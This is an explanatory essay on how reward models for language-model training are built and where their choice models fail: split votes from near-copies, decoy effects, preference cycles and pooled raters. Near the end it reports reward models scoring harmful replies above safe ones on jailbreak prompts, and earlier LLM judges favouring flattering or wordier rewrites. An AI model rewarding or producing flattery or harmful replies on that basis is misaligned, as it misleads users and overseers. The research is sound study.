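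Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped 10% of the tasks because even those three differed too much, and another 22% of the samples because the average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the filtering removed the hardest cases. The remaining pairs contain far less disagreement than Sparrow's training data, so the score gaps of a reward model trained on them will overstate how often people agree.

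All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Their overall scores on RewardBench were:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
| Pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then pairwise loss | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled pairwise loss | 93.7 |
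| Writing a justification, then naming the better reply | 88.1 |

Regression did better than the ordinary pairwise loss, mainly on safety and the harder chat questions, while the pairwise loss did better on reasoning. With 2,985 test items, chance could easily move a score by half a point, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Training on both ratings and preferences gave the best score, which suggests that they contain partly different information. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

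The scaled loss multiplies the pairwise loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strong the preference is, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger preferences in the data. Suppose seven of ten raters call a short reply slightly better and the other three call a long one much better. The weighted votes are 7 for the short reply and 9 for the long one, so the long reply gets the higher score although most raters prefer the short one. This may be desirable if strength of preference should count, but the score gap then no longer predicts how often raters will prefer one reply to the other.

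The margin version subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the score gap before applying the logistic function. For a strong preference, a gap of 3 has the same loss as a gap of 0 in the ordinary version. The margin also breaks the link between score gaps and probabilities, and it didn't improve the overall result when training started from scratch.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe a third option, which turns each preference strength into a target probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 for the strongest preference and 0.6 for the weakest, so the gaps can't grow forever. They object that developers choose these probabilities by hand, like margins and scaling factors. The targets would fit the Elo scale only if 95% of people agreed with a typical strong preference, which a developer could check by collecting repeated ratings.

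### Models that compare replies directly

A generative reward model is a language model that processes the prompt and both replies as one text, then predicts a token, such as "A" or "B", to indicate the better reply, rather than scoring each reply separately. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, compared this design with ordinary reward models, training each kind on 400,000 and on 40,000 examples from one preference dataset. The ordinary models were more accurate on new examples from the same dataset, while the generative ones were more accurate on RewardBench, which has different kinds of prompts. The second result, which the researchers describe as preliminary, matters more for reinforcement learning, where the replies gradually move away from the training data.

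Their full method adds a stage before preference training in which the model learns to write two replies to each prompt, without any labels. It then learns from preferences with label smoothing, which gives the winner a target of 0.9 and the loser 0.1. If d is the difference between the values that the model gives to "A" and "B" before the softmax, and the rater preferred A, the loss is

−ln logistic(d) + 0.1d

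The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss, so the generative model learns from the same kind of loss as a scoring model. The second term penalises large gaps. The total is lowest at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, where the logistic function equals 0.9. Unlike the centering penalty, label smoothing therefore limits the gap between the two values, even if the same reply wins every time.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method was 11.0 points more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, and 5.1 points more accurate than an ordinary generative one. The 5.1-point lead is a fairer measure of the effect of the extra training stage and the smoothing, because the 11.0-point lead also includes the effect of switching to a generative model.

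To score a single reply, GRAM generates a reference reply to compare it with. It presents the two in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second position, then averages the probabilities that the reply being scored wins. The score lies between 0 and 1, like the logistic reward that Fu and colleagues used, but it depends on how good the reference is.

The smoothing formula also works for more than two labels, so a generative model could in principle choose among four replies with a softmax over "A", "B", "C" and "D". This would resemble Sparrow's loss, but the value for "A" could change with the wording of the other three replies, which can't happen in Sparrow's reward model.

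## When raters' choices do not fit the softmax

Sparrow's reward model gives a reply the same score whatever other replies are on the screen. Turning such scores into choice probabilities requires three assumptions about raters:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two replies don't depend on which other replies the rater sees.
- Transitivity: if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C.
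- A single population: the same scores describe every rater, and any remaining differences between raters are random noise.

Real choices can violate all three. The damage depends on how developers collect the comparisons and what they use the scores for.

### Near-copies split the vote

Suppose a user asks what to cook for dinner. Reply A suggests a lentil curry and reply B suggests roast chicken. Half of the raters prefer each, so the two replies should have the same score. If a third reply suggests the same curry in slightly different words, the raters who want chicken still pick B, while the others split evenly between the two curry replies. Each curry reply then gets 1/4 of the choices and B gets 1/2.

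The softmax fits these shares exactly if B's exponentiated score is twice that of each curry. B then scores ln 2, or 0.69, above A, which is about 120 Elo points. This gap implies that B would win 67% of head-to-head comparisons with A, but they actually tie. With three versions of the curry, the error grows to ln 3, or about 191 Elo points.

The error arises because the derivation of the softmax from noisy impressions assumes that the noise for each reply is independent, but a rater who likes one curry will like the other too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out that when impressions are correlated like this, the softmax can't correctly predict choices from a different set of options. Every pair in this example ties, so comparisons between two replies don't reveal the correlation. It shows up in the three-way choice, because three unrelated and equally popular replies would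 each get a third of the votes. The softmax can't represent similarity, so training turns it into a difference in score.

Near-copies are a particular risk for reward models because the candidate replies often come from a single language model. If that model usually writes the popular kind of reply, those replies split the votes of the raters who prefer that kind. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of raters like two replies equally and the other 40% prefer a third. The votes split 30, 30 and 40, so the third reply gets the highest score even though only a minority prefers it.

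Xu and colleagues extend this to a theoretical model with two camps of raters, each preferring one kind of reply and indifferent between replies of that kind. Their proof implies that a kind gets the higher score only if the share of raters who prefer it exceeds its average share of the replies shown, counting only comparisons that contain both kinds. In their simulation, 60% of raters preferred the first kind, and the original language model wrote it 80% of the time. The share of raters needed is then 50% when comparing two replies and 66% when comparing four. A language model trained on choices between two replies consistently wrote the popular kind, while one trained on larger comparisons consistently wrote the other kind. With more than two replies, the more often the original model writes the popular kind, the more raters must prefer that kind for it to get the higher score.

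Xu and colleagues also ran a test on real text, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question 70% of the time. It picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time whether it saw two answers or four. The researchers then trained a small version of PaLM 2 on 800 comparisons with the softmax preference loss:

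- With one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher and predicted about 70% of the choices in test pairs.
- With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy on the same test fell below 50%.

This reversal follows from arithmetic. Three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the votes get 23% each, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer, so the best-fitting scores put GPT-3.5 ahead by 0.25. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 should lead by 0.85. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly but is a poor guide to how often it matters, because the raters were simulated and the comparisons were deliberately lopsided. The paper also presents only one prompt, although the researchers say others gave similar results.

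*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model with a softmax that includes the option of rejecting every reply. It defends the softmax's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives as "a tolerable approximation" when the prompt is fixed, but accepts that correlated replies would need a richer model. Several replies sampled from one model for the same prompt seem quite likely to be correlated.

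Sparrow's standard four-reply comparison partly guarded against false score gaps by including two replies with evidence and two without. If half of the raters want evidence and half don't, each reply gets a quarter of the votes, so no gap appears. This balance doesn't help if three of the four replies give the same answer.

### Pairs, rankings and context effects

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a larger choice into pairs might be more robust, though they didn't test it. In the dinner example, A beats B in 1/4 of the comparisons and B beats A in 1/2, so the odds are still 2 to 1 and the gap is still 0.69. The raters chose with both curries in view, and rearranging the results afterwards can't undo the split vote. Sparrow's triples have the same problem.

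Full rankings contain the missing information. Raters who want curry rank both curries above the chicken, and the others rank both below it. Curry A then beats chicken B in half of the rankings, so training on all the pairs gives three equal scores. On the same rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss errs in the opposite direction, and its best-fitting scores put B about 0.25 below A. Near-copies are therefore a reason to prefer InstructGPT's method of training on every pair from a ranking, even though the Plackett-Luce loss is more precise when its assumptions hold.

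Developers can also show raters only two replies. This prevents a split vote, but pairs have context effects of their own. A hurried rater can easily choose based on a single conspicuous difference, such as whether a reply includes evidence. Glaese and colleagues tried to avoid this habit by evaluating Sparrow in comparisons of three replies.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar weakness in language models that act as judges. They rewrote replies that a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The judges switched to the rewritten reply about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7.

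In another test, the replies followed the formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. When judges compared the replies in pairs, they declared a tie in at most 7.3% of pairs, but when they scored each reply separately, the scores were identical at least 84.6% of the time. Pairwise comparison seems to magnify small differences in style, although a coarse scale can also hide real differences in quality. Neither test shows whether a third reply would have helped.

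Besides splitting the vote, a third reply can distort choices through the decoy effect, which *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes. People become more likely to choose an option when they also see one that is worse than it in every respect but at least as good as its main rival in some respect. For example, a detailed answer with a source might take votes from a short answer if raters also see a less detailed answer with a weaker source. In a softmax, adding a reply can only lower the probabilities of the others, so no set of fixed scores can reproduce this effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect in language models that chose between job candidates, though a decoy that was worse than both main candidates had little influence. Sparrow's distractors can't have acted as decoys, because DeepMind added them to the training examples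 and raters never saw them beside the real replies.

Tripathi and colleagues measured how often changing a third reply reverses a judge's preference between two others. Two Llama 3 models judged replies A and B alongside a third reply, then judged them again with a different third reply. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger judge and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the third reply came first on the list, the figures rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency that would occur even with the same third reply. But the test also misses changes in the odds between A and B that don't reverse their order, and these can be large.

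### Preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent order. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the model requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that raters prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 75%, the larger of the other two rates. A rate of 80% satisfies both conditions but doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

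If raters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when raters have consistent rankings and no majority vote is tied, a reward model can match every majority preference only if there is no such cycle. Training on these raters' pairwise choices gives all three replies equal scores, which predict an even split on each pair instead of the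 actual 2-to-1 majority. If the raters instead pick the best of all three replies, each reply gets one vote, so equal scores fit the data perfectly and the data don't show the cycle.

Several studies have measured cycles in the choices of language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 7.6% and 10.8% for two Llama 3 models on a different dataset. Human raters may be more or less consistent than these models.

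Cycles in the data can arise from noise even if the underlying preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose replies A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with independent noise in each judgement. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.73, and C to A with probability 0.12. All three happen together 6.4% of the time, and the opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of such trios contain a cycle by chance. With three equal scores, the figure is 25%. Rates of 5% to 15% are therefore compatible with noise. A better test would repeat the judgements and check whether one direction occurs more often than the other, which shouldn't happen under the Bradley-Terry model.

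*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests another source of cycles in language models' choices. A model may sometimes follow one coherent ordering and sometimes another, and pooling its choices produces a cycle, much as with the three raters.

One response is to keep the Bradley-Terry model and clean the data. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks for inconsistent groups of labels and corrects or down-weights those that conflict with a trusted reward model. Combining human and machine labelling achieved 93% agreement on objective preferences and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labelling alone. Cleaning makes sense when cycles come from careless labelling, but it removes real disagreement when they come from groups of raters with different tastes.

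The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) can represent a cycle. It replaces each reply's score with a list of numbers and computes a preference from two lists, using a formula whose sign reverses when the replies swap places. For replies with the numbers (a, b) and (c, d), one such formula is ad − bc. If three replies are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, this formula gives 0.87 for each step around the circle, so each reply beats the next about 70% of the time.

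On four datasets built to contain cycles, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models reached 50.0% to 62.9%. The Bradley-Terry models could not have scored 100%, because any single ranking of three replies in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. The researchers built the cycles by mixing criteria, such as preferring one reply for its honesty and another for its helpfulness. The results show that the general preference model can learn cycles, but not whether ordinary preference data contain many.

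A cycle also leaves no best reply to train towards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a way of writing replies that no alternative would beat more than half the time. In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium is to write each reply a third of the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such a mixture remains well defined even when no single reply beats all the others. The method needs more computation if the network has to read two replies together, because Sparrow's eight candidates would take 28 pairwise comparisons instead of eight scores.

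### Raters who want different things

Pooling raters can distort scores even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. If training includes all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time. Without C, A would have the higher score, even though no rater ranks C first.

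Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pairwise training ranks replies by their average win rate, given unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a penalty that keeps the scores finite. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn more points for higher places on each ballot. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) confirmed in a simulation that adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. With two options, reinforcement learning from human feedback favoured the one that most people preferred. When a third was added to the data, it gave almost all the probability to the other original option. The paper recommends maximal lotteries, which, like Nash learning, choose a mixture that no alternative beats on average. Their result did not change when the third option was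 added.

If the 60% and the 40% instead choose the best of all three replies at once, A gets 60% of the votes and B gets 40%, so the softmax preference loss correctly ranks the majority's favourite first. But this method counts only first choices, like a plurality election, so similar replies can split the vote. Pairwise training avoids this problem, but it lets weak replies change the order of strong ones.

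Near-copies can affect pairwise training too, because they change the average win rates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with descriptions of Paris and simulated raters who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies to the data, and then descriptions about art did. Their remedy weights each reply by the share of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the data. Near-copies then split a weight between them, and adding them barely changed the scores in the experiment. The researchers don't claim to know how common near-copies are in real datasets.

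Disagreement among raters affects the size of the score gaps as well as the order. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) treats pooled comparisons as a mixture in which each user has a separate Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half of the users score A 3 points above B and the other half score it 1 point below. The average gap is 1, but A wins 61% of the comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would give a gap of only 0.45. Once raters differ, the choice formula is "also a social-choice assumption" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

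Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters' disagreement has the same distribution for every reply and is independent between replies, then under mild conditions the learned scores still rank replies by their average value to raters. Raters who differ in many small ways may come close to meeting these assumptions, but two groups that want opposite things don't.

The best evidence that pooling matters in practice comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Its raters chose the more helpful reply in one half of the data and the more harmless reply in the other, but the input to an ordinary reward model doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety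 training.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows are for a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. The cautious version ranks replies by a score near the bottom of that range, so a reply that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other ranks low. It has roughly half the rate of harmful preferences of the ordinary model trained on both halves, but is two points less accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution instead of a single score and shows that the Bradley-Terry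 model is a special case.

The disagreement in this experiment came from different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much differences in personal taste matter. Sparrow's data also mixed instructions, because it included GopherCite's comparisons. The effect was probably milder there, since both replies in those comparisons had evidence and the network could partly recognise the comparisons by their format.

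### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only to put replies in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true scores leaves the best reply unchanged. Its probabilities therefore don't have to fit the Bradley-Terry formula for it to find the best reply. The Bradley-Terry model has this property of correct ordering, which they call order consistency, but so does a simpler method based on an ordinary binary classifier. They compare the two in more than 12,000 training runs.

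This defence is a good answer to the objection that raters' noise may not follow a logistic curve, because the reply with the higher true score is also more likely to win under Thurstone's normal curve. But the defence assumes that each reply has a fixed true score. A cycle has no right order, and when the majority's favourite differs from the reply with the highest average win rate, someone has to decide which order is right. Near-copies can also reverse the order, as in the example with votes of 30, 30 and 40.

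Even a correct order is enough for only some of the ways developers use the scores:

| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several replies to one prompt | Order within the prompt |
| Declining to answer below a fixed threshold | Order across prompts |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Size of the gaps |
| Sparrow's reranking with rule probabilities | Size of the gaps and position of the zero |
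| Predicting how often people will prefer a reply | Gaps that equal the log-odds |

Reinforcement learning is the most important case where the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the original model writes three replies equally often, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The ideal model then writes the best reply 67% of the time. Raising the top score from 2 to 5 keeps the order the same, but the ideal model now writes the best reply 98% of the time. The gaps also matter without a KL penalty when training has to trade better replies to one prompt against worse replies to another.

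Sun and colleagues recommend having raters compare replies to different prompts, so that replies can be ordered across prompts. These comparisons would also measure the offsets between contexts, which choices between replies to the same prompt leave undetermined. But this is a strange judgement to ask for, since a rater might have to decide whether an answer about boiling eggs is better than an answer about tax.

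Developers who need accurate score gaps can test them by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability and counting how often the higher-scoring reply wins in each group. Raters should compare those replies two at a time. In the dinner example, held-out choices among all three replies would appear to confirm the false gap of 0.69, but direct comparisons between the curry and the chicken would show a tie.
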